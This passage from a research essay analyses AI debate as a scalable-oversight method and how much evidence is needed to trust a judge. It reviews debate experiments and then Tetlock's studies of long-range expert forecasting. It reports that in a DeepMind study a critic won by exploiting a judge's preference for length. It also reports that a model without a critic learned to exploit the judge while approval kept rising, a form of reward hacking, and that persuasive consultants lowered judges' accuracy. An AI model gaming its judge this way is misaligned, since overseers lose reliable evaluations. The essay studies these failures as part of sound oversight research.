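Something close to the merely persuasive debater has appeared in practice. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind trained one model to solve maths problems and to criticise its own solutions before a weaker AI judge. In early runs with no word limit, the critic's critiques grew longer and it soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. A critic that wins almost every time must be winning against correct solutions as well as wrong ones, so its truth advantage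 is close to zero. A limit of up to 150 words fixed the problem but left the critic less room to explain itself.

In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) propose a similar measure that uses the judge's probabilities. If the judge gives a truthful debater's answer 80% and a lying debater's answer 60%, the score is log(0.8) − log(0.6), or about 0.29. They argue that the judge's accuracy can be misleading on its own. Suppose a judge believes whatever a single AI adviser claims. On a sample of school maths questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer more than 90% of the time, so this judge would look excellent. But the judge would have believed the adviser just as readily if it had lied, so the adviser's score is zero.

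A positive truth advantage doesn't always show that a debater helped, either, because the judge may already have been leaning the right way. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19, half of them with mainstream views and half with sceptical ones. In some sessions, a single AI consultant argued for an assigned answer. The results imply that the consultant won 84% of the time with the right answer and 63% with the wrong one, a truth advantage of 21 points. But before the consultant argued, 61% of the judges' answers were right and 39% wrong, a gap of 23 points, so the consultant didn't widen the gap. When two AI debaters argued opposite sides, the gap grew from 26 points to 40.

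### How many decisions must resolve

Let p₁ be the debater's win rate with the better option, p₂ its win rate with the worse one, and p̄ the average of the two. To show that p₁ is higher than p₂, the number of independent resolved debates the laboratory needs on each side is:

n = ((1.645 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))) / (p₁ − p₂))²

For the helpful debater, with win rates of 70% and 50%, the numerator is 1.140 + 0.571, or 1.711. Dividing by 0.2 and squaring gives 73.2, so the laboratory needs 74 resolved debates in which the debater had the better option and 74 in which it had the worse one. The laboratory would need 18 of each kind if the truth advantage were 40 points (80% against 40%), and 296 of each if it were 10 points (65% against 55%).

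If every debate is about a different decision, 74 debates on each side require 148 resolved decisions. The imaginary laboratory resolves 15 every three years, so it would need about 30 years, or more than 60 after allowing for shared assumptions.

The laboratory could debate each decision twice, with the debaters swapping sides. If the two results were independent, 74 decisions would be enough. But if the judge leans towards one option, a debater will tend to win when arguing for it and lose when arguing against it. With a correlation of −0.5 between the two results (an illustrative figure), the laboratory would need about 110 decisions. If the judge always picked the same option whoever argued for it, the swapped debate would add nothing.

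Having a model debate a copy of itself doesn't reduce the number of decisions needed either. When one copy wins, the other loses, so the truth advantage is the judge's accuracy minus its error rate. An advantage of 20 points means the judge is right 60% of the time, so the laboratory still needs the 153 decisions already calculated for that accuracy.

Choosing between two debaters takes even more evidence, because both truth advantages are uncertain. To show that the helpful debater has a larger truth advantage than the merely persuasive one, the laboratory would need about 146 resolved debates on each side for each debater, if every debate were about a different decision.

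### What repeated debates can add

AI debates are cheap, so a laboratory with 15 resolved decisions could debate each one 100 times to get more data. It would then have 1,500 scored verdicts, but still only 15 outcomes.

Suppose the judge sides with the better option in some fraction of the debates about each decision. The fraction might be 90% for one decision and 30% for another. Let B be the variance of these fractions between decisions, and W the average variance between repeated debates about the same decision. The average of k debates about one decision varies around the judge's overall accuracy with a variance of B + W/k, because repetition averages out only the second part. Averaging over n independent decisions divides the total by n:

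variance of the average = B/n + W/(nk)

The table uses illustrative values of n = 15, B = 0.10 and W = 0.14. B and W add up to 0.24, the variance of a single verdict at 60% accuracy. The last column gives the number of independent decisions, each debated once, that would be as informative as the debates in that row.

| Debates per decision | Standard error | Equivalent decisions debated once |
|---|---|---|
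| 1 | 0.126 | 15 |
| 5 | 0.092 | 28 |
| 10 | 0.087 | 32 |
| 100 | 0.082 | 36 |
| Unlimited | 0.082 | 36 |

Running five debates per decision nearly doubles the information, but going beyond about ten adds almost nothing. With these values of B and W, even with unlimited repeats, the laboratory would need about 62 resolved decisions to show that a judge with 60% accuracy beats a guesser.

Real judges can be about as consistent as this example assumes. In a 2025 study, Carro and colleagues collected 24 judgments on each subjective question, varying the debaters and the order of the arguments, and the judge chose the same side 84.5% of the time. That implies a W of roughly 0.13. If the judge's overall accuracy were 60%, B would be about 0.11. Repeated judgments with the same two debaters would probably agree even more often.

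Repeated debates are more useful for finding faults in the judge. In some of the same study's debates, one debater could reply to the other within each round. Across 290 judgments for each pair of models, the judge clearly favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings. A laboratory could find that bias without resolving any decisions, and could remove it by having both debaters submit their arguments at the same time. A critic that wins nearly every debate may also point to a fault in the judge, since the critic is unlikely to be right every time.

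### What debate experiments have found

Researchers could measure truth advantages because their questions had answer keys. Khan and colleagues used science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read and quote from, and software marked which quotations were genuine. Judges who saw a debate were much more accurate than judges who saw only the question and the possible answers. The more persuasive debaters also had larger truth advantages, which is encouraging for a laboratory that can measure only wins. But when a single consultant argued for an assigned answer, more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate.

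Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the tests to maths, coding, logic and questions involving images. Debate beat consultancy on all the tasks when the consultant's side was assigned at random. That is a weak comparison, because half the time the judge in a consultancy hears only the wrong side. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, summarise the 2024 results as showing that debate offered little benefit over letting the judge answer directly when the debaters had no hidden information.

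Newer experiments have tested judges who hold firm beliefs and judges who can see everything the debaters can. Carro and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known developments in science and technology, and recruited judges so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model solve a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and another say whether the solution was right. They scored the judge by macro-F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

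| Experiment and judge | Questions | Without debate | With debate | 95% interval with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, AI judge | 400 about stories | 48% | 76% | 72–80% |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | 153 about stories | 60% | 88% | 83–93% |
| Rahman and colleagues, human judges | 121 COVID-19 claims | 63% | 70% | 66–74% |
| Carro and colleagues (2026), human judges | 100 science and technology claims | 41% | 58% | 48–68% |
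| Carro and colleagues (2026), GPT-5.2 | The same 100 | 85% | 90% | 85–96% |
| Carro and colleagues (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 | The same 100 | 85% | 79% | 71–87% |
| Elasky and colleagues, Qwen3.5-35B | 976 programming problems | 0.66 (macro-F1) | 0.83 (macro-F1) | 0.80–0.86 |

The programming interval comes from the study itself. The others are rough calculations based on the number of questions or, for the human studies on COVID-19 and on science and technology, the number of sessions or judges. These calculations assume independence, so the intervals are probably too narrow. The COVID-19 study had 448 debate sessions but only 121 claims. With an illustrative correlation of 0.3 between sessions about the same claim, those sessions would provide about as much information as 247 independent ones. Debate's ten-point lead over consultancy would still be hard to attribute to luck.

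The human result on science and technology is better evidence that debate corrects false beliefs than that judges end up more accurate than chance. The percentages imply that 92 people judged those debates, and their improvement from 41% to 58% was statistically significant. But they started below 50% because the experiment had recruited misinformed judges, and 92 people guessing at random would reach 58% or better about 9% of the time.

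The number of questions also matters a great deal for the logic puzzles. Elasky and colleagues estimated that debate improved on consultancy by 14.0 points on 976 programming problems, with a 95% interval of 10.5 to 17.8. They got the same estimate on 120 puzzles with a different pair of models, but the interval was wider, from 6.1 to 22.7. They detected no difference in two other pairings, but those tests could reliably detect only gains of at least about three to five points, so they may have missed smaller ones.

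The DeepMind experiment tested training a model on the judge's verdicts. On new maths problems, the debate-trained model reached 74.7% accuracy at its peak, compared with 72.6% for a model trained without a critic and 77.3% for one trained directly on the right answers. The model without a critic then got worse as it learned to exploit the judge, while the judge's approval kept rising. Kenton and colleagues point out that without an answer key, a developer wouldn't know when to stop training.

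### Do the results carry over to research strategy?

The answer keys let researchers score hundreds or thousands of debates, but they also limit which questions researchers can use. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and rated as unambiguous. Rahman and colleagues chose contested claims, but removed any that reliable sources couldn't verify or that depended heavily on the date. A strategic decision would fail both filters, because informed people disagree about it and nobody yet has the evidence to settle it.

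There are still reasons to expect some transfer. Much of an argument about strategy concerns things a judge can check, such as whether a past experiment had a control group or whether a plan needs more computing power than the laboratory owns. Elasky and colleagues found that when debate helped, it was mostly by exposing wrong solutions, and the share of these that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. They suggest that a critic could similarly point out a hidden causal assumption in a research proposal or a confounding factor in an experiment, though they didn't test this. The COVID-19 results suggest that debate can also work when judges start with strong opinions. Judges with mainstream views were 15 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. For sceptics the difference was about 5 points and could easily have been due to chance.

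The main reason for doubt is that the debaters in these experiments usually had access to the answer. They could read the story, consult scientific sources or check the code, and debate helped pass what they knew to the judge. Carro and colleagues (2026) suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. Two debaters arguing about a research direction may know more than the judge about past work, but neither knows how the direction will turn out.

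The conditions for debate to work are also hard to check without known correct answers. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions and the judge tested the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In one pairing where debate failed, the judge checked the solution for itself in 67% to 82% of the reviewed cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. A laboratory can see from transcripts whether its judge checks claims about strategy, but it can't tell whether its critic is better than its judge until enough decisions have resolved.

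Truth may also have little persuasive advantage when judges are unsure. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that language models were equally persuasive for true and false answers when people had low confidence. The models were less persuasive for false answers only when people were already confident of the truth. Arguing for the truth also helped language models less than it helped human persuaders, and the researchers think this advantage might shrink further as models become more persuasive. Khan and his co-authors found the opposite trend in debates about stories, but their judges could rely on verified quotations, which have no equivalent for claims about the future.

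More questions of the same kind would not settle the disagreement. The variance formula applies to types of task as well as to decisions. Thousands of programming problems reduce the uncertainty about programming, but not the variation between programming and research strategy. Results varied widely even within the work of Elasky and colleagues, where the gains over consultancy for the five pairings were 14.0, 14.0, 15.7, 1.4 and −0.2 points. If these were a random sample of pairings, a rough 95% prediction interval for a sixth would run from a loss of 14 points to a gain of 32. Research strategy is further from those tasks than they are from each other, so its prediction interval should be at least as wide.

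The 2025 study of subjective questions comes closest to a debate without an answer key. Carro and colleagues recorded each model's opinion beforehand and found that all four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they already believed. This could help the judge, because the more persuasive debater would tend to be the one that agreed with its assigned side. But the judge would be learning what the models believe, which helps only if their beliefs about research directions are more accurate than chance.

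## Does the accuracy of expert forecasts fall to chance at long range?

A debater's beliefs about a research direction can help a judge only if someone can forecast its long-term results better than chance. According to a widely repeated finding that goes back to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, expert forecasts about five years out are little better than guesses. If this held for research, a laboratory could learn how every one of its decisions turned out and still not find a skilled judge, because there would be no skill to detect.

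### The Expert Political Judgment project

Tetlock began this work in the mid-1980s and published the results in his 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*. He recruited 284 experts in fields such as political science, economics and journalism. In a summary of the project, also titled *Expert Political Judgment*, Collins describes the typical participant as having a doctorate and about 12 years of experience.

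Each expert made short-term and long-term forecasts about four countries, two inside their specialism and two outside it. There were about 17 questions per country, on subjects such as elections, inflation, defence spending and ethnic violence. Most questions offered three possible futures. For example, the largest party in a parliament could lose that position, keep it or strengthen it. The expert rated the likelihood of each future from 0 to 10, and the three ratings were supposed to add up to 10.

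Accounts of the project differ on how many forecasts it collected. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) gives about 29,000 and Cato Unbound, an online magazine, gives 28,000, but a review of *Superforecasting*, Tetlock's 2015 book with Dan Gardner, gives 82,361. The largest figure probably counts each forecast's three ratings separately, since a third of it is about 27,500. The smaller figures are a better guide to the amount of evidence, because an expert's ratings of two futures determine the rating of the third.

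Tetlock scored the experts on calibration and discrimination. To calculate the two scores, a researcher sorts the forecasts into groups by stated probability. Let f be the probability stated in a group, o the share of that group's events that happened, and ō the share of all events that happened. Averaging over all N forecasts, with n in each group:

calibration score = Σ n(f − o)² / N

discrimination score = Σ n(o − ō)² / N

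Brier score = calibration score + ō(1 − ō) − discrimination score

Forecasts are better when the calibration score is low and the discrimination score is high. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to half of the events, of which 10% happen, and 80% to the other half, of which 70% happen. Every stated probability is ten points too high, so the calibration score is 0.1² = 0.01. Overall, 40% of the events happen, and each group's rate is 30 points from that, so the discrimination score is 0.3² = 0.09. The variance of the outcomes is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so the Brier score is 0.01 + 0.24 − 0.09 = 0.16.

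Tetlock compared the experts with two baselines that used no knowledge of politics. One was pure chance, which he nicknamed the dart-throwing chimp. Tetlock and Gardner say in *How to see the future and know it when you see it* that some people can't beat it. On a question with three possible outcomes, it gives each a probability of one third, so its discrimination is zero. The other baseline was a set of simple rules that always predicted that existing patterns would continue.

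The average expert was slightly more accurate than chance and slightly less accurate than the simple rules, according to Cato Unbound. Experts did beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, but Collins reports that they did no better in their own specialism than outside it, and that years of experience made no difference. Their style of thinking did make a difference. Tetlock distinguished hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything, from foxes, who combine many small ideas. The foxes had better calibration and discrimination. When events surprised them, they moved their beliefs about 59% as far as probability theory required, compared with 19% for the hedgehogs.

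Experts were also overconfident. About 15% of the events to which they gave little or no chance happened, and about 27% of the events they called certain did not. They still had some ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, since the "certain" events happened about five times as often as those given little or no chance. A laboratory could make good use of a judge with that record if it treated the judge's certainty as a probability of roughly 73%.

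### "Toward chance five years out"

In *Superforecasting*, Tetlock wrote that in this research "the accuracy of expert predictions declined toward chance five years out". He attributed this to small causes growing into large effects in complex systems, and added that nobody had shown they could predict geopolitics or economics ten years ahead beyond the obvious. An article he co-wrote for *Foreign Policy*, quoted in Farnam Street's *The truth is that prediction is hard often impossible*, says that most experts do "only marginally better than dart-throwing chimps" when predicting events five years ahead.

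The two statements are easy to confuse. The first is about how much accuracy experts lose as the horizon lengthens, and the second is about how much they have left. Experts who barely beat chance on one-year forecasts would still barely beat it on five-year forecasts, even if their accuracy hardly declined.

Muehlhauser checked the scores in the 2005 book and found that the gap between short-term and long-term forecasts was smaller than he had first assumed. In the book, "short-term" means one to two years, and "long-term" usually means three to five. The scores below come from the notes that Open Philanthropy published with his article. The third and fifth columns convert them to the percentage of variation in outcomes that the forecasts predicted, using Tetlock's rule of thumb that a discrimination score of 0.01 corresponds to about 6%.

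| Forecasts | Calibration score | Typical gap between probability and frequency | Discrimination score | Variation predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, short-term | 0.023 | 15 points | 0.027 | 16% |
| Experts, long-term | 0.026 | 16 points | 0.021 | 13% |
| Non-experts, short-term | 0.024 | 15 points | 0.023 | 14% |
| Non-experts, long-term | 0.020 | 14 points | 0.021 | 13% |

The experts' discrimination was already low in short-term forecasts, and it was about 22% lower in long-term ones. Among the "non-experts", who were experts forecasting outside their own field, discrimination fell by less than a tenth and calibration improved slightly. Accuracy moved toward chance at longer range, but most of the gap between these forecasters and a perfect one was already there at one or two years.

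We also can't tell from the scores when accuracy would fall to chance. Suppose, for illustration, that the short-term forecasts looked 1.5 years ahead on average and the long-term ones four years, and that discrimination kept falling in a straight line. Discrimination would then reach zero about 13 years out for experts and 30 for non-experts. Experts are unlikely to lose all foresight 17 years before non-experts do, so the gap mainly shows that two points are too few to project the rest of a curve.

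The book had almost no evidence on horizons beyond five years. Tetlock had asked about the next 10 and 25 years, but by 2005 only a few of the 10-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due. The book grouped those few with its other "long-term" forecasts.

Most forecasts in the Good Judgment Project looked only one to six months ahead, but the project's unpublished final report to IARPA, as described by Muehlhauser, plots discrimination (how well forecasts separated events that happened from those that didn't) up to about 375 days before a question closed. At that distance, ordinary forecasters were roughly at chance, while superforecasters were well above it and about as accurate as they were at 125 days. In a class published by Edge (2015), Tetlock said that superforecasters were about as accurate 400 days ahead as ordinary forecasters were 80 days ahead.

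Ordinary forecasters' accuracy thus fell to chance about a year ahead in one project, while the earlier experts still beat chance at three to five years in another. The experts may have been better forecasters, but the questions also differed. Many tournament questions ask whether something will happen by a fixed date, and these become easier as the date approaches even if forecasters' foresight doesn't improve. If an event has a 5% chance of happening each month, the chance that it happens before the deadline is 46% with a year to go and 5% with a month to go. A forecaster who knows only the monthly rate can therefore be much more confident in the last month. How accuracy changes with time to the deadline depends partly on the type of question.

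### Forecasts that took 25 years to score

By 2022, Tetlock's longest forecasts could be scored. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, reports the results. It appeared online in 2023 and in the journal *Futures & Foresight Science* in 2024.

In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked people how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, with a test explosion as proof, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders through secession, war or negotiation. The researchers chose these subjects because nuclear status and borders change slowly and have known warning signs, so experts had a fair chance of predicting them, unlike the name of the American president 25 years ahead. But they left out countries such as Iceland because anyone could have guessed their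 nuclear plans.

The forecasters spent about a minute on each country. They chose probabilities from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points, and were told to answer zero if the true figure seemed closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of answers were zero.

Averaged over the three horizons, experts on nuclear proliferation had a Brier score of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for non-experts. On borders, experts scored 0.097 and non-experts 0.092, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The next table breaks the scores down by horizon. Its "base rate" column shows the score for forecasting the same probability for every country, equal to the observed frequency of changes, which no forecaster could have known in advance.

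| Subject and horizon | Questions with a change | Base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 1 of 42 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 4 of 42 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 5 of 42 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 4 of 40 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 5 of 40 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 9 of 40 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

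Whether accuracy fell to chance depends on what counts as chance. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25, and every group did much better than that, even at 25 years. The base rate is a stricter standard. At 25 years, the nuclear experts' error was about half the base rate's. On borders, both groups' error was about a third lower than the base rate's at 5 and 10 years, but only about an eighth lower at 25. By this standard, the border forecasts came close to chance at 25 years, unlike the nuclear experts' forecasts.

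Error grew with the horizon on both subjects. Tetlock and colleagues estimate that the Brier score rose by 0.002 for nuclear questions and 0.005 for borders with each additional year of horizon. The rate for borders was 2.5 times as high, though rounding alone means the ratio could be anywhere from about 1.8 to 3.7. Together, horizon and expertise explained only 5% of the variation in scores on each subject.

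Part of this growth in error would have occurred even if forecasters' skill had not declined. Changes were more common over 25 years than over five, and Brier scores are worse when outcomes are more varied. The error from forecasting the base rate also rose, from 0.02 to 0.10 on nuclear questions.

In five-year forecasts, nuclear experts gave an average probability of 58% to the changes that happened and 3% to those that didn't, a gap of 55 points. In 25-year forecasts, the averages were 72% and 9%, so the gap widened to 63 points. In non-experts' forecasts on borders, the gap narrowed from 33 points to 27.

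A longer horizon can make a question easier when the forecaster knows what will happen but not when. Someone who was sure in 1988 that North Korea would build a bomb, and expected it within ten years, would have been wrong to predict one by 1998 but right to predict one by 2013. Similarly, a judge of research might correctly believe that a direction will eventually succeed but be wrong about whether it will do so within the laboratory's three-year window.

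### How people stretched a five-year forecast to 25

Researchers can test whether one person's forecasts for several horizons fit together without waiting for any outcome. If an event has the same chance f of happening in each period, independently of the others, the chance that it happens at least once in T periods is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

A 1% annual risk of nuclear war becomes a 63% risk over a century. People who add the annual risks get 100%, and people who average them get 1%. If the risk stays constant, a forecaster who gives an event a 20% chance over five years should give it 36% over ten and 67% over 25.

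The forecasts in the follow-up missed this formula by an average of eight percentage points and simple addition by ten. Most people who started at 10% or more raised their estimates too little for the longer periods. Because the nuclear experts' estimates were closest to the formula, Tetlock and colleagues think that more logical forecasters were also more accurate. But in their test, expertise was not a statistically significant predictor of how closely people followed the formula (p = 0.31).

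A laboratory could run this check on an AI judge immediately by asking it for the chance that a direction produces a given result within one, three and five years. A judge that gave a lower chance for five years than for three would be unreliable. Passing the check would be only weak evidence of foresight, since a model could apply the formula perfectly to a bad initial estimate.

### How much evidence did the study have?

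Only 13 people took part in 1988. Four of them counted as nuclear experts, and on some questions only three of those four answered. In 1997 there were 34 participants, including 11 nuclear experts and nine border experts. Participants were classified as experts based on their own answers about their careers and publications. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge these problems and describe the long-range questions as a sideline on which few people expected forecasters to show any skill.

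There were even fewer events than experts. Five of the 42 nuclear questions had a positive outcome at 25 years, but they concerned only three countries: India and Pakistan, which tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea, which did so in 2006. Pakistan and North Korea each counted twice because Tetlock had asked about them in both years he posed questions. Across all three horizons, ten of the 126 scores had positive outcomes, five of them for Pakistan.

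A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations suggests that these ten outcomes produced a little over half of the experts' lead, and the other 116 scores produced the rest. If the three countries had never tested a weapon and everyone's forecasts had been unchanged, the non-experts would have scored slightly better, because the experts had given those countries much higher probabilities.

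The researchers tested the experts' lead by comparing the two groups' average scores on each of the 126 combinations of question and horizon. The lead was 0.40 standard deviations, which gives a test statistic of 0.40 × √126 = 4.5, far above the 1.645 needed to pass. But this test treats the scores for Pakistan within 10 years and within 25 years as unrelated. The 126 scores cover only 23 subjects (22 countries and a catch-all for terrorist groups). If scores on the same subject had a correlation of 0.5, to take an illustrative value, the 126 scores would provide about as much information as 39 independent ones, and the test statistic would fall to 2.5.

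That is still enough to pass, and 39 is the number of independent questions needed for 80% power to detect a lead of that size. The experts' lead is therefore unlikely to be statistical noise alone. But the calculation relies on a normal approximation, which works poorly when three countries account for so much of the result.

Adding forecasters would not have solved this. A comparison of the 34 individual participants in 1997 also favoured the nuclear experts, but all 34 were scored against the same history. With 340 participants, the researchers could have measured more precisely how experts' opinions about Pakistan differed from other people's, but they would still have had only one history of Pakistan to check those opinions against.

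The evidence that experts have no advantage on borders is also limited. The researchers had 120 scores from 40 questions at three horizons, which would be equivalent to about 60 independent questions at the same illustrative correlation. A test of that size can reliably detect only a lead of at least about 0.32 standard deviations. The non-experts led by 0.08, so an expert advantage on borders as large as the nuclear one looks very unlikely, but a small advantage of about 0.1 can't be ruled out. Several of the nine border changes were also related, with three involving Ethiopia, two Russia and two Serbia.

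### Near misses and alternative histories

With so few events, a different reading of one of them might change the result, so Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts under other assumptions. They did this where people disputed what had happened, such as whether India was already a declared nuclear power before its 1998 tests, and where the outcome was clear but had nearly been different.

For the second kind, the researchers and their colleagues looked back in 2022 and judged how plausible other outcomes had been. They considered countries that had acquired nuclear weapons but might not have, and countries that hadn't but might have. They judged only an Iranian bomb to be at least moderately plausible, so they recoded Iran as a nuclear power from 2008 to 2022 and recalculated everyone's scores.

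| Change to the record | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|
| India counts as a declared power from 1988 | Five-year scores stay the same to two decimal places |
| Iran has a bomb between 2008 and 2022 | Nuclear experts' lead rises from 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations |
| Iran, Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya all get the bomb | Nuclear experts' lead falls to 0.36 |
| China and India's border counts as changed | Both groups' 25-year border scores worsen from 0.15 to 0.17 |
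| Quebec, Scotland or Kurdistan breaks away | Border experts still have no significant lead or deficit |
| Nuclear war breaks out between 1997 and 2007 | Nuclear experts do worse than non-experts, at 0.85 against 0.73 |

The experts gained from the Iranian recoding because they had been more worried about Iran than the non-experts, and they lost from the hypothetical nuclear war because they had been less worried about nuclear war. In 1997, nuclear experts gave war a 5% chance within ten years and an 11% chance within 25, compared with 13% and 18% for the non-experts. No war happened, so the experts' lower numbers scored better. Tetlock and colleagues point out that the reversal follows logically, because whoever gives an event the lower probability will always look worse if it happens.

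These exercises test how sensitive a score is to particular events, but they can't make up for the missing evidence because nobody knows how likely each alternative was. If the true risk of nuclear war over those 25 years had been 20%, the non-experts' 18% would have been the better forecast, but the experts would still have had an 80% chance of scoring better.

The choice of alternatives also matters. The researchers judged it implausible that India, Pakistan and North Korea would have stayed out, the change that would have reduced the experts' accuracy most. They may be right, but they made that judgment knowing what had happened. Tetlock's earlier project found that experts were prone to hindsight bias, which means they tended to see past events as more predictable than they were.

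A laboratory could still use the method on its own decisions. Suppose a judge backed a project that succeeded only because a rival laboratory happened to release a key tool. Staff could rescore that verdict as a failure and check whether the judge still looks skilled. If its record depends on two or three such cases, they should be cautious about following it. They would do better to choose which cases to rescore before seeing how each one changes the judge's score.

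### Skeptics and Meliorists

Tetlock and colleagues describe two schools of thought on this question. Radical Skeptics hold that tiny events, which no one can measure or predict, can change the course of history, so any apparent long-range skill is luck. Moderate Meliorists also expect accuracy to decline, but at different rates on different subjects. They think stable forces leave some things predictable for decades, and that people with the right knowledge will predict them better.

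Meliorists regard the nuclear results as the first systematic evidence of long-range skill in geopolitical forecasting. The experts gave higher probabilities to changes that happened than to changes that didn't. They also beat non-experts whether the comparison covered only the three countries that tested weapons, those three plus Iran, or a wider set including Iraq, Syria and Libya. This answers the complaint that the experts won by giving low probabilities to easy cases such as Sweden.

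Skeptics can reply that the researchers chose easy subjects in a fairly calm period, that the nuclear result is an isolated exception, and that expertise still failed on borders, which made up nearly half of the questions. Tetlock and colleagues concede much of this, writing that whatever predictability they found came from "posing easy questions in a placid period of history" and warning against sweeping conclusions.

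Meliorists explain the border result by arguing that the study of secession has fewer reliable principles than nuclear engineering. They could also blame the rushed conditions, though Tetlock and colleagues note that the nuclear forecasters were rushed too. Either school can explain away almost any result afterwards, so the researchers want the two sides to design studies together and say beforehand how much each possible result would change their minds.

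In their example of such a bet, Skeptics might expect expertise to give no lead beyond five years, with a standard deviation of 0.10. Meliorists might expect a lead of 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.15. If a study measured the lead exactly and found 0.40, that result would be about 800 times as likely under the Meliorists' expectations as under the Skeptics'.

This study can't measure the lead exactly. If its nuclear scores carry as much information as 39 independent questions, the standard error is 1/√39 = 0.16. Combining that with each side's uncertainty gives standard deviations of √(0.10² + 0.16²) = 0.19 for the Skeptics and √(0.15² + 0.16²) = 0.22 for the Meliorists. A lead of 0.40 is 2.1 standard deviations from what the Skeptics expected and 0.9 from what the Meliorists expected. The odds in the Meliorists' favour therefore fall from 800:1 to about 5:1.

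The border result, a deficit of 0.08, instead favours the Skeptics by about 3 to 1, assuming 60 independent questions. If each side had made the same prediction for both subjects, the two results together would favour the Meliorists by slightly less than 2 to 1. These odds are only a rough illustration, partly because the published leads pool the five-year forecasts with the longer ones. But they suggest that someone who was undecided before the study should still be close to undecided about expertise in general, and more hopeful about expertise on nuclear proliferation.

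The two schools also disagree about how accurate forecasts are beyond 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues fitted a curve to the scores and extended it. On that curve, border forecasters lose their advantage over answering 50% to every question just after 50 years, while nuclear experts keep theirs for more than a century. But they had only three horizons to fit, and extending the curve assumes that the world will keep changing at a similar rate, which skeptics have no reason to accept.

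### Are research bets like nuclear weapons or like borders?

The best argument for some optimism is that the laboratory's three-year window is short by these standards and falls within the range where Tetlock's experts kept most of their discrimination. If a judge of research strategy has any foresight at one year, the 2005 scores give little reason to think it will be gone by year three.

Slow-moving subjects are also a poor model for research because they have a default forecast that is usually right. At 25 years, a forecaster who always predicted no change would have been right on 88% of the nuclear questions and 78% of the border questions. A laboratory choosing between interpretability and adversarial training has no such default, because it wants to know which of two new approaches will work better. Even a judge who understands how slowly institutions and budgets change may have no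 advantage there.

Nuclear forecasters also had good clues. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that four questions might be enough to reproduce much of the experts' judgment:

1. Does the country have an active weapons programme?
2. Does it believe that its existence is under threat?
3. Could alliances or treaties calm its fears?
4. Could sanctions, force or aid persuade it to stop?

A country is a high risk if the answers to the first two questions are yes and the answers to the others are no. Researchers can learn such a list from decades of cases, and the physics of a bomb doesn't change. Nobody has shown that a similar list exists for research directions. Laboratories can follow trends in computing power and benchmark scores, but both options in a decision may depend on the same trends, in which case the trends don't help to choose between them.

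If expertise improves forecasts only in fields with durable principles, a judge of research strategy may resemble the border experts more than the nuclear ones. The principles that would settle a choice of research direction are often what the research is supposed to discover. The border experts had published on secession and territorial disputes, yet their forecasts were no better than those of other well-educated people. A laboratory should therefore not assume that its most knowledgeable model, or its most senior researcher, has the best judgment about which direction to pursue next.

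The comparison would be even harder if the pace of research changed. Tetlock and colleagues expect accuracy to decay faster when base rates are unstable, as they would be during a sudden wave of border changes. If research speeds up, a judge that learned how often ambitious projects succeeded before may apply the wrong success rate to new projects.

Accuracy also depends on how people write the questions. Muehlhauser notes that Tetlock chose his questions carefully, with precise wording, fixed answers and a history from which to estimate base rates. Grant investigators at Muehlhauser's foundation wrote theirs quickly and often had no such history, so he expected their forecasts to be less accurate, other things being equal. But he also noted that some grants depend on long-run trends continuing, which may be easier to predict than which party will hold a majority two elections from now. A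 laboratory could sort its strategic decisions in the same way, and would have more reason to trust a judge on those that depend on a steady trend than on those that depend on a future discovery.

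## Does a good short-range record vouch for long-range judgment?

Even if some judges can forecast well several years ahead, a laboratory can't wait that long to find out which ones. It could instead ask every candidate hundreds of questions that resolve within months, such as what the next model will score on a benchmark, and then trust the best scorer on strategic decisions. This assumes that short-range accuracy carries over to long-range judgment, and so does asking a superforecaster about the year 2100.

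A good short-range record is evidence of good long-range judgment only if the short-range score reflects skill as well as luck, and if judges with more short-range skill also tend to have more long-range skill.

### How luck hides the link

The reliability of a score is the share of the variation between judges that comes from real differences in skill. It is 1 if luck plays no part and 0 if the scores are pure luck. A researcher who has scores at both ranges will see a weaker correlation between them than the one between the underlying skills:

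observed correlation = true correlation × √(short-range reliability × long-range reliability)

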